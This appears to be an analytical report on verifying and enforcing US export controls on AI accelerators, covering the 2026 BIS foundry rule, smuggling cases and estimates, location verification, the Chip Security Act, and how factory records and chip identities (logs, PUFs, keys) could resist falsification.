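The latest change, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came into force on November 19, 2026. Most of it concerns data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned companies. A shorter part narrows the foundry rule.

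Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the change as reducing the options of foundries and packagers whose customers are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is. The Korean press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that a transistor count can no longer clear a chip if the designer or its parent is in China, Russia or another country in the same US risk groups, or in any of the five newly added countries. This applies whether the foundry or an approved packager provides the attestation. Chips from these designers can now avoid the presumption only if BIS trusts the designer itself.

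According to 이, smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor test, and the change is meant to stop Chinese money from reaching Korean and Taiwanese foundries through front companies in Southeast Asia. Chinese-owned companies cannot become approved, so a Chinese designer that wants a chip made at 16 nm or below has to apply for a license.

TSMC reacted within days. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (Business Times, 2026), a Reuters report citing two people familiar with the matter, describes instructions to halt the affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer has a US license. Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28 nm and 40 nm processes for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC told Reuters that it would comply with the new regulations and that it does not comment on market rumors. The report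 does not give the number of wafers involved.

Before this, according to the article, TSMC could check the computing power and other technical features of some Chinese designs and decide whether they fell outside the controls. In 2025, BIS argued that physical facts about a chip were more reliable than the customer's claims. In 2026, it decided that those facts were not enough for some customers, in effect abandoning the check for Chinese customers. Its stated aim is to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in other countries, and its summary does not suggest that foundries were miscounting transistors.

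Under the new approach, TSMC would have needed a license for Sophgo's 7 nm chips because Sophgo was openly a Chinese company, regardless of the chips' size or whether they were really for Huawei. A license application also states the product, quantity and recipient, so the government has a quantity on record for any chips it allows.

The approach is weaker against a company whose Chinese ownership is hidden. BIS now requires foreign foundries to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A foundry can measure a die to within a fraction of a percent, but to establish ownership it must rely on company registers, questionnaires and whatever the customer discloses. Factory records therefore become less useful for enforcement as the rules depend more on who the customer is.

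The rule may still change. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. When it took comments on the 2025 version, the American chip industry's trade association sent a long list of questions about the foundry provisions (SIA, 2025).

### What is checked and what is taken on trust

An attestation is a signed statement, and its reliability depends partly on the penalty for signing a false one. For TSMC, that could be a fine in the billions or the loss of its approved status. Reliability also depends on whether anyone could discover that the statement was false, which varies a lot across the facts the rules cover.

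| Fact | Who vouches for it | Where contrary evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | Foundry | Teardown of a finished chip |
| Transistor count | Foundry or approved packager | Measuring the dies in a finished chip |
| Performance of chips bound for China | Exporter | Laboratory tests, required before export |
| Quantity sold to authorized designers | Foundry | Records of the designer and the packager |
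| Quantity shipped to American users | Exporter | Production records, and the customers themselves |
| Who owns the designer | Designer, after checks by the foundry | Company registers, intelligence, or a chip that turns up in the wrong place |

Anyone who obtains a chip can use it to test the facts in the first three rows, even years later and without the cooperation of the company that made it. The two quantities can't be tested this way, because examining one H200 doesn't show how many others there are. They can only be checked against somebody else's records, and BIS does not appear to do this systematically. The foundry rule has no equivalent of a nuclear plant's material balance, since a foundry reports what it sold to certain designers but no packager has to report what it received.

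The facts about customer identity are the least reliable, as the Huawei case showed. Export officials care about them most, because a large die made at TSMC can be legal for one customer and forbidden for another.

The rules also depend on foundries wanting to keep their access to American technology and customers, as TSMC and Samsung plainly do. SMIC, which makes Huawei's dies in China, has already lost much of that access and has no comparable reason to report its production to the US government, so the quarterly reports do not narrow the wide range of estimates of Huawei's output.

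## What does a factory count miss once chips have been sold?

The TSMC dies that reached Huawei were diverted before anyone had built them into accelerators. When NVIDIA's accelerators are diverted, it is mostly after a sale that looked lawful, by which time the factory's count is complete and may be accurate. In a material balance, that count is the opening stock, the number of accelerators of each model that went onto the market. It doesn't show where they are a year later. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

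CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published a study of this problem in October 2026. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about the study, study co-author Jacob Feldgoise gives two reasons why smuggling is easy. American companies design most of the chips but have them made abroad, where US police have trouble detecting a diversion or stepping in. The designers also often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller first, and each sale is another chance to divert it.

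### The cases that have come to light

Court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists the main ones, which add up to about 157,000 chips allegedly diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025. Two cases make up more than four-fifths of that total.

The larger case, at roughly 80,000 chips, involves the server maker Supermicro. The Justice Department accuses several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips to an intermediary, which passed servers on to China. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and they appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth ended up there.

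The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs by November 2025, while NVIDIA had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. Comparing these figures amounts to a material balance, with about 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for. It doesn't show where they went. Some could have been in storage or at sites NVIDIA had not seen, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

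Courts have dealt with some smaller cases. According to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that the plea deal indicates reached China. At the smallest scale, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips in about half a year.

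### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Tavenner cites an unattributed estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The closest match is Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives a figure of 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its computing power.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first takes the reported smuggling cases, discounts them for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use vendors. The two should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer.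 The median is 530,000 H100-equivalents for the first estimate and 700,000 for the second, and their ranges overlap considerably.

The weakest number in the first estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, a 25% detection rate would imply a total of 400,000, while 10% would imply a million and 80% would imply 125,000. The second estimate has a similar weakness because, following earlier work, it puts a vendor's volume anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

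| Estimate | Period | Chips, median and 90% range | H100-equivalents, median and 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates. The first row comes from a model that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) built by extrapolating from known cases. The agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its assumptions about vendors largely from CNAS.

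Analysts disagree even about the minimum. Feldgoise treats the exposed schemes as a lower bound on total smuggling. Epoch AI says its list is neither a lower nor an upper bound, since most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have arrived, but it still thinks the true total is almost certainly higher than the listed total.

These ranges are far wider than the uncertainty about production. Epoch AI's total for NVIDIA's shipments was within about 2% of the company's own figure, while the top of its range for smuggled chips is about five times the bottom. Better factory records would improve the shipment total but barely change the smuggling estimate.

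### Methods of checking a chip's location

BIS finds diverted chips through trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign customers. These methods do catch smugglers, but Feldgoise thinks they are struggling with AI chips. The CSET study asks whether location verification, meaning any method of checking where a chip is after sale, would help. It reviews five categories:

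- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation mechanisms

The last category includes satellite positioning (GPS), estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based location verification. In the ping-based method, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would take at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance, because a busy network also causes delays. The method therefore needs trusted servers fairly close to the chips, and it can show which region a chip is in much more easily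 than which building.

CSET judged the methods on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It concluded that only physical inspections and ping-based verification currently meet all four criteria. The others are not secure enough, and some are also not verifiable or accurate enough. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four.

Researchers compared physical inspections with software-based location verification by simulating more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario, in part because inspectors have to travel. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions research suggesting that the firmware update needed for location verification might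 cost less than a million dollars to roll out. But location verification could still miss most diverted chips, and the result depends on the range of conditions the researchers chose to simulate.

Feldgoise says ping-based location verification has "serious limitations that reduce its usefulness," and the study keeps physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. Location checks would give investigators leads and cost smugglers money. Feldgoise expects this to deter some smuggling but says the amount is unknowable. He thinks it is impossible to stop all smuggling, and the aim is to find and break up the large rings.

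### What a register of chips would add

A location check covers only the chips that respond to it. Suppose a cloud company has bought 10,000 accelerators and 9,400 of them reply from the right country when pinged. A regulator can't identify the other 600 from the replies alone, but can do so by comparing the replies with a register built from factory and sales records.

So the register's main contribution is a list of the chips that ought to exist. On-site inspectors could also use it to choose chips at random to examine, which would be hard without a list. When a chip turns up in the wrong country, investigators could use the list to find its first buyer and start there. TSMC probably already has most of the production records for such a list, if Cankaya is right about its database, and NVIDIA has records of the first sale.

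The register can't show why the 600 chips sent no signal. Under the ping-based option now before Congress, a GPU would signal its location when it comes online, so a chip still in its box would send nothing. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company's chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months after they reach a data center. Other chips will have broken down. Unless owners report breakages, scrapping and resale, the register will become less useful every year as it fills with chips that no longer exist or that belong to somebody else. The oldest way around this was to have employees watch a production run at the fab, travel with the chips and account for every sealed crate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls that expensive and prone to abuse, and it would be unworkable for millions of chips.

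A register also repeats any mistake about the first buyer, such as listing a front company instead of the real buyer. The register only works if a chip can be verified as the one listed, which is a separate problem.

A chip can pass a location check while someone in another country uses it remotely. A factory register with a location check doesn't cover the user or the use, which Avellar and Grunewald treat as separate checks. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the committee's Republican chairman, Senator Tim Scott, mentioned reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Epoch AI leaves this kind of access out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally permitted it when the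 estimate came out in April 2026.

### NVIDIA's position

NVIDIA used to dismiss allegations of smuggling as "tall tales" and say there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Foundation for Defense of Democracies [FDD], 2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded to Scott at the hearing that people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips. Huang maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

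The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that Huang blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and attributed the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer." That is consistent with the court cases, which mostly involve intermediaries, though it is also the account that suits NVIDIA best.

Huang's testimony about Megaspeed weakens the case for leaving inspections to the seller. When NVIDIA investigated its shipments to Megaspeed, the company blocked some of those efforts. According to Huang, it began to look as if Megaspeed did not want NVIDIA to see every box, and NVIDIA's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. A seller can refuse further orders, but it can't force a customer to allow inspections. NVIDIA says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and both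 it and the Justice Department are still investigating. Senators also questioned Huang about a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which he had not reported to NVIDIA's board.

NVIDIA has apparently been more positive in private about whether tracking is technically possible than its trade association has been in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote in March 2026 that the tracking mandates then before Congress were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays a different account from Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill. Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond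 to the magazine.

Foster's version has some public support. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. NVIDIA would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports location checks, points out that modern GPUs can already prove their configuration to a remote party, a feature that NVIDIA sells for confidential computing.

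NVIDIA's reluctance may have more to do with its customers than with engineering. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of its chips, and the company responded that they contain no "kill switches" or encrypted backdoors. Transformer notes that neither timing a signal nor the bill requires such features, but that may not reassure Chinese customers much.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether someone has diverted the chip.

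*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that the bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, with ping-based verification and on-site audits among the options. Rehman, who reports having no legal training, rightly points out that the bill calls the audits "periodic," which doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. The department could still require both.

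The bill's prospects have improved a lot. By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to put it and two other export control measures into the annual defense bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Scott agreed on December 3, the day of the hearing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval needed and that the text of the package could come out within days. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the companion measures, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

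The Chip Security Act will probably become law if it stays in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Even then, the requirement might not take effect until the end of 2027. Under the March wording, it would apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so accelerators already installed in foreign data centers would apparently not be covered until someone moves or sells them.

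## How well would factory records and chip identities withstand falsification?

A register of accelerators can be wrong in three ways. The record may be false, for example if a wafer map lists 40 good dies when the wafer had 45. The identifier may be false because someone has put another chip's number on a package. Or the record and identifier may both be genuine but not match what is in the box, because the accelerator with that number is no longer there.

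Most safeguards protect only one kind of information. Better wafer tracking, for example, would not have kept TSMC's dies from reaching Huawei, because only the customer's name was false.

### Who might do the falsifying

An outside thief, an employee, the company and the state have very different powers over a factory's data.

| What is false | Outside thief | Employee | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
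| Record | Has to break into the factory's systems | Can make false entries within the limits of the job | Runs the database and decides what goes into it | Can order several companies to make matching entries |
| Identifier | Can copy or replace a visible mark | May have access to marking or test machines | Chooses and writes the numbers | Can use the company's machines and its own laboratories |
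| Link to the object | Can swap goods in transit | Can swap goods in a warehouse | Controls what visitors see | Controls whether visitors get in |

Passwords on a factory's tracking system keep out thieves and limit what employees can access, but they don't stop the company from falsifying records, because the company issues the passwords. A state has the same powers and a much bigger budget. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments might spend billions of dollars to subvert the checks in an AI agreement. They therefore want safeguards that make cheating much harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

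### The factory's computers

The chip industry already has standards for keeping outsiders and malware away from its machines, including two that SEMI published in early 2022. One of these, E187, sets a baseline for fab equipment that covers operating systems, network security, protection of individual computers and security monitoring. According to SEMI, toolmakers have to build these features in before they ship a machine, particularly if it runs Windows or Linux. SEMI quotes James Tu, TSMC's head of corporate information security, as saying that TSMC took the lead in promoting E187.

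E188 deals with malware that arrives during installation, repairs and upgrades. It covers access to machines through networks and removable media, and it applies to equipment already in the fab. A third standard, E191, followed in October 2024. It defines how suppliers report the operating system and version on each computer they connect to the factory network, which should make outdated systems easier to find. A SEMI working group plans a major revision of E187 to cover more kinds of equipment and more internal components.

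These standards barely cover the tracking record itself. Cristal Standards' training page *SEMI E188* notes that E188 excludes the MES (the factory's central tracking system) and other computers that the factory provides. The standard therefore helps protect the machines that supply data to the MES, while the factory's owner is responsible for the database that stores the data. A foundry has good commercial reasons to protect that database, but SEMI did not design E187 or E188 to stop a foundry from falsifying its own data.

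Each machine in a fab keeps its own log of the steps it performs, so a false history in the manufacturing execution system (MES) would conflict with many machines' logs unless someone altered those too. That would be hard for an employee but easier for the company, which owns all the logs and would have had plenty of time to alter them if an inspector came a year later.

### Records that nobody can rewrite

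Cryptography can take away that time. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general design in 2026 for logs built from these parts. In the design, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a company signs a statement about an item and sends it to a "transparency service," which checks the signature, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The examples come from software, but the design also suits statements about hardware.

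The log must be append-only, so that nobody can change, delete or reorder its entries. It must also prevent "equivocation," in which the operator shows different versions of the log to different people. An auditor with access must be able to replay the log and check that the operator followed its published rules when registering each entry.

Logs of this kind usually arrange the hashes in a tree. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single top hash depends on every entry. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighboring hash at each level, and anyone can then recalculate the top hash. A proof for a log with n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. In the IETF's example, a log with eight entries needs a proof of three hashes. If NVIDIA makes 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, and the log has one entry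 for each, a proof would need 23 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

A foundry would not want to publish its wafer maps, so the design lets it sign and register a hash of each map and keep the map itself. An inspector who later receives a map can hash it and check the result against the registered hash. For counting chips, the most useful feature of such a log may be that a foundry would have to settle on any lie about a wafer when it registered the map, before it knew which wafers an inspector would ask about or what the packaging firm would report.

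The log's operator could also be dishonest, so the design lets a company register the same statement with several services and collect a receipt from each. Shared ledgers, or blockchains, serve a similar purpose because many parties hold copies. *BlindMarket* (2026), a proposal for trading chip designs, reviews several ledgers for tracking chips. One records each chip's identity and ownership, and another, ICToken, follows chips from fabrication to the end user. According to the paper, existing schemes focus mainly on what happens after fabrication. A ledger that begins with finished chips can show who has held each of them, but it cannot reveal dies that were never entered.

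### Authentic records and true records

A valid signature proves who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true. If a foundry signs a statement that a wafer had 40 good dies when it had 45, the signature will be valid and the log will preserve the false number. In the IETF standard, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable."

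If the Bureau of Industry and Security caught TSMC signing a false count, the bureau would have evidence that TSMC could not disown and could impose a heavy fine. A government that ordered a false entry would have much less to fear, because the company would answer to that government's own courts.

Omissions are even harder to deal with. An append-only log guarantees that nobody has removed an entry, but not that the factory logged every wafer. In the nuclear inspectors' terms, the log helps verify correctness but does very little to verify completeness.

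The usual reply to this objection is to compare the record with other people's records and with the physical goods. The IETF design allows the first comparison, since several companies can sign statements about the same item, even conflicting ones, and the reader decides whom to trust. For an H100, the foundry could state how many dies it shipped, the packager how many it received, and the memory maker how many stacks it delivered. A foundry that hid 1,000 dies would need a packager willing to hide them too, and finishing the accelerators would still require 5,000 memory stacks.

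Comparing statements from the foundry, the packager and the memory maker is more useful when the companies are independent of each other. When TSMC both makes and packages the dies, two of those statements come from the same company. When one government has power over all three, their statements might agree only because it gave them the same instructions.

People in the industry also see the need for outside checks. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) summarizes a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD, which competes with NVIDIA in accelerators. Jayanna wants every major manufacturing step to leave a permanent record, cryptography to link the design files, manufacturing data and finished silicon, and third parties to audit the result so that customers don't have to rely on the company's word alone. This proposal is aimed mainly at customers worried about tampering and counterfeits, so its auditors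 might never check whether the company had left any wafers out of the records.

Only a physical check can find production that was never recorded. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could be checking fabs and auditing inventories within a year if governments were determined enough, though they have low confidence in most of their time estimates. If inspectors found wafers on the production line that had no entry in the log, they would know the log was incomplete, even if every existing entry had a valid signature.

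### What counterfeit chips look like

Most of the evidence about false identifiers comes from the trade in counterfeit parts. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Winning the Battle Against Counterfeit Semiconductor Products* (2013) reported that most counterfeits were real components with new, false markings, often taken from electronic waste. ERAI's *Counterfeit Awareness* cites a US government survey of the defense industry in which 39% of respondents had come across counterfeit electronic parts between 2005 and 2008.

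ERAI collects reports of suspect parts from distributors and test laboratories. ERAI's *2024 Annual Report* lists 1,055 reported parts for 2024, and Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* lists 748 for 2025. The fall is mostly due to a single batch of 248 parts that the US government reported in 2024. Without that batch, the decline was about 7%. The figures are a poor guide to how many counterfeits exist, since they depend on who looks and who reports. Original manufacturers submitted only 4% of the reports in 2025.

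Of the suspect counterfeits in 2025, 24% had passed electrical testing and 12% had failed it, so two-thirds of those with a reported result had passed. Akhoundov thinks the true share is probably higher, because people who report a part often leave out the tests it passed. A chip can therefore work as expected and still be mislabeled.

Chip sales rose by about 26% in 2025 while reports of suspect parts fell. Akhoundov suggests one reason is that high-end AI components are harder to counterfeit because of their complexity and the rules around them. That seems plausible, because an old chip with an H100's markings could not do an H100's work, and a buyer would notice soon after switching it on. But regulators are more worried about a genuine H100 with the wrong number or owner on file, which ERAI's figures do not cover.

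One of Akhoundov's examples shows that a production count can reveal a problem with goods on sale before anyone examines them. Omnetics, which makes electrical connectors, learned that distributors in China were offering more of its product than it had ever made.

### Marks and stored numbers

Anyone who can read a mark can also copy it. *SPOQchain* (2024), a design for tracing products through a supply chain, makes this criticism of barcodes, and Scher and Thiergart likewise say that basic serial numbers are "not adversarially robust," meaning they won't hold up against a determined opponent.

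SEMI's T20 standards, written for ordinary commerce, let a company check whether a device's code is genuine. According to the abstract of the main T20 standard, counterfeiters may substitute a product anywhere in the chain of distribution, and the risk grows when authorized distributors run out of stock. Chinese buyers of restricted accelerators face an extreme version of this shortage, because authorized distributors cannot legally supply them. Circuits Assembly's *New SEMI Standards Counter Fake Chips* explains that secure serial numbers do not prevent codes from being copied or stolen but can reveal that it has happened. If the same code turns up in Texas and in Malaysia, at least one package has a false mark, but the duplicate can be detected only if people in both places check their codes against the same database.

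The electronic chip ID inside the die is much harder to alter than a mark on the package, so it is well protected against thieves, resellers and customers. It offers no protection against the manufacturer, whose own equipment writes the number. The number also never changes, so anyone who has read it can repeat it. The ID is useful to an inspector who has the chip on a test bench, but it can't show a remote server whether the number came from the chip or from a list.

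### Identities from manufacturing variation

A physically unclonable function (PUF), which identifies a chip by the random differences between its transistors, is harder for the chip's own maker to forge. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) describes these differences as impossible to replicate precisely, even for the original manufacturer.

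*SPOQchain* lists three properties that a PUF needs. A given chip must always give the same response to the same challenge, different challenges must produce unrelated responses, and no two chips may respond alike. In a memory-based PUF, the challenge is a memory address and the response is the value at that address at power-up.

Someone has to enroll a PUF before it can be used to identify a chip. According to *Physical Layer Security* (2020), the verifier applies a set of challenges to the new chip and stores a hash of each response in a database. Later the verifier repeats the challenges and compares the results. Because responses are slightly noisy, the chip uses stored "helper information" to reproduce the exact key it had at enrollment.

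Noise in the fingerprint's responses is the main engineering problem. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi explain that changes in temperature and voltage can flip some bits, and that aging makes the responses less reliable. They also cite a study in which most memory cells kept a stable response across a wide range of temperatures. Data-center accelerators run hot for years, so aging could be a bigger problem for them than for the small connected devices in the survey. How much of the chip the fingerprint covers also matters. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes a type of fingerprint whose cells a designer can spread across several blocks to give a signature of the whole chip.

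Even a perfect PUF shows only that a chip is the same one that was enrolled earlier. The name, date and customer stored with its fingerprint are ordinary data, only as reliable as the people who entered them. Whoever runs the enrollment also decides which chips to enroll. If a factory left out 1,000 accelerators, their fingerprints would match nothing in the database. An inspector would have good evidence of a violation, but only after finding one of those chips.

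Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi add that a device with authentic chips can still be compromised if somebody has replaced or modified other parts of it. For accelerators, the fingerprint of a logic die would not show how much memory is beside it or which server it is in.

### Keys that let a chip identify itself

Location checks and other remote methods require a chip to prove its identity over a network, usually with a private key. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server checks the signature against the public key on file. The random number is new each time, so an old signature can't be reused. The private key never has to leave the chip.

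The check then depends on the key staying inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart call this "the main security issue" for remote location checks, since anyone who extracted the key could make another chip pass for the original. A register would then keep listing an accelerator in Singapore when it was somewhere else. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart found it unclear how well NVIDIA has protected it. They think existing chips would probably not be secure against the most capable states, because the chips do not appear to have gone through extremely rigorous testing. They based this judgment on public information in 2024 and did not test the H100.

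The specialists interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) were even less optimistic. One said that whenever the security community had got hold of a hardware security module, a device built to protect cryptographic keys, it had broken the module's guarantees. Academics in the field said that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to stress-test their products. These are the impressions of a few people whose job is to find flaws. Still, a national laboratory may need much less time to break a device that withstands a smuggler for years, and the interviews give little reason to think that any current product is an exception.

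If governments needed new accelerators with stronger security, Scher and Thiergart would expect development to take at least two years, including extensive testing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that when the same chip has to do the AI work and also verify it, tighter security may delay or change the whole product, and its maker will resist that.

One way around this is to put the security in separate hardware. Scher and Thiergart discuss placing a simple secure processor beside the accelerator, with both inside an enclosure that disables the accelerator if anyone tampers with it. The processor would not need to be fast, so manufacturers could make it quickly and add it to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one or two years, and production and installation another year. Installing the processor would require physical access to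 every accelerator, so chips that nobody can find would not have one.

Keys are also vulnerable to falsification at the factory, because chips receive them there. Scher and Thiergart worry that a state could build a hidden weakness into a security feature during production. One side of an agreement might also distrust an enclosure made by the other. Scher and Thiergart propose that a small group of experts from each country examine the designs, then test a few randomly chosen chips to confirm that the factory followed them. Testing a few chips would reveal a weakness present in every chip, if the tests can detect it, but would probably miss a weakness present in only a small number of chips.

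### Tying the identity to the object

Inspectors who rely on labels and paperwork can inspect the wrong object. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which announced the Supermicro indictment, alleges that the defendants fabricated documents about the end user and set out thousands of non-working replica servers for inspection after the real ones had gone to China. The charges are unproven, but if they are true, the server maker's production records could have been entirely accurate even though the customer's name was false and the servers in the warehouse were fake.

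A replica cannot sign a random number with a genuine chip's key or reproduce its PUF responses, so inspectors can detect replicas far more reliably by switching on and testing a random selection of chips than by reading serial numbers off boxes. Testing chips in storage takes longer because they must be unpacked and powered first.

Between visits, the published proposals rely on older methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-evident seals on the chips, cameras pointed at them, and joint monitoring of the gates where equipment enters and leaves a data center. Gate monitoring has a precedent in the START nuclear arms treaty, which set rules for continuous monitoring. Seals and cameras do not prevent anything on their own, as Scher and Thiergart say of tamper-evident chips. Somebody has to be willing to act on what they show, and they have to stay in place for as long as the chips are worth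 stealing.

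## How few companies would have to take part, and will that last?

Checking companies' records against each other is easier to organize when there are few companies, though there are also fewer independent records to compare. Outside China, very few companies make leading accelerators. Whether the number stays small depends mostly on how fast Chinese factories grow.

### Foundries, memory and packaging

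TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%. These shares cover all chips made for other companies and probably understate TSMC's lead in accelerators. TrendForce says demand for AI server chips kept TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines fully booked. IDC (2026), another research firm, expects TSMC's share to reach 44% in 2026, but it uses a wider definition of the market that includes companies making chips they design themselves.

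TSMC has rivals at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm chips to market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). These were a laptop processor and a phone processor, so they don't show that either company could make large accelerator dies at a good yield. Still, a register meant to last several years should probably include all three foundries.

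Three companies sell nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives second-quarter revenue shares of 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. A quarter earlier, SK Hynix had 58% and Samsung 21%. Shares can change quickly, but the same three companies remain at the top.

Epoch AI expects Chinese-made HBM to go into about 240,000 of Huawei's accelerators in 2026. The three shares, which add up to 101%, leave no visible room for a Chinese supplier because this is too little HBM to show up in a table of world revenue. An inspector who overlooked it would still miss a lot of accelerators.

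Revenue is also a poor guide to quantity. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that revenue from DRAM, the class of memory that includes HBM, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The amount shipped rose by only about 4%, according to the Chinese news report *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (凤凰网, 2026), and higher prices explain the rest. ASML (2026), the Dutch maker of lithography equipment, sold 300 new systems in 2025, down from 380 in 2024, while its total revenue rose by 16%.

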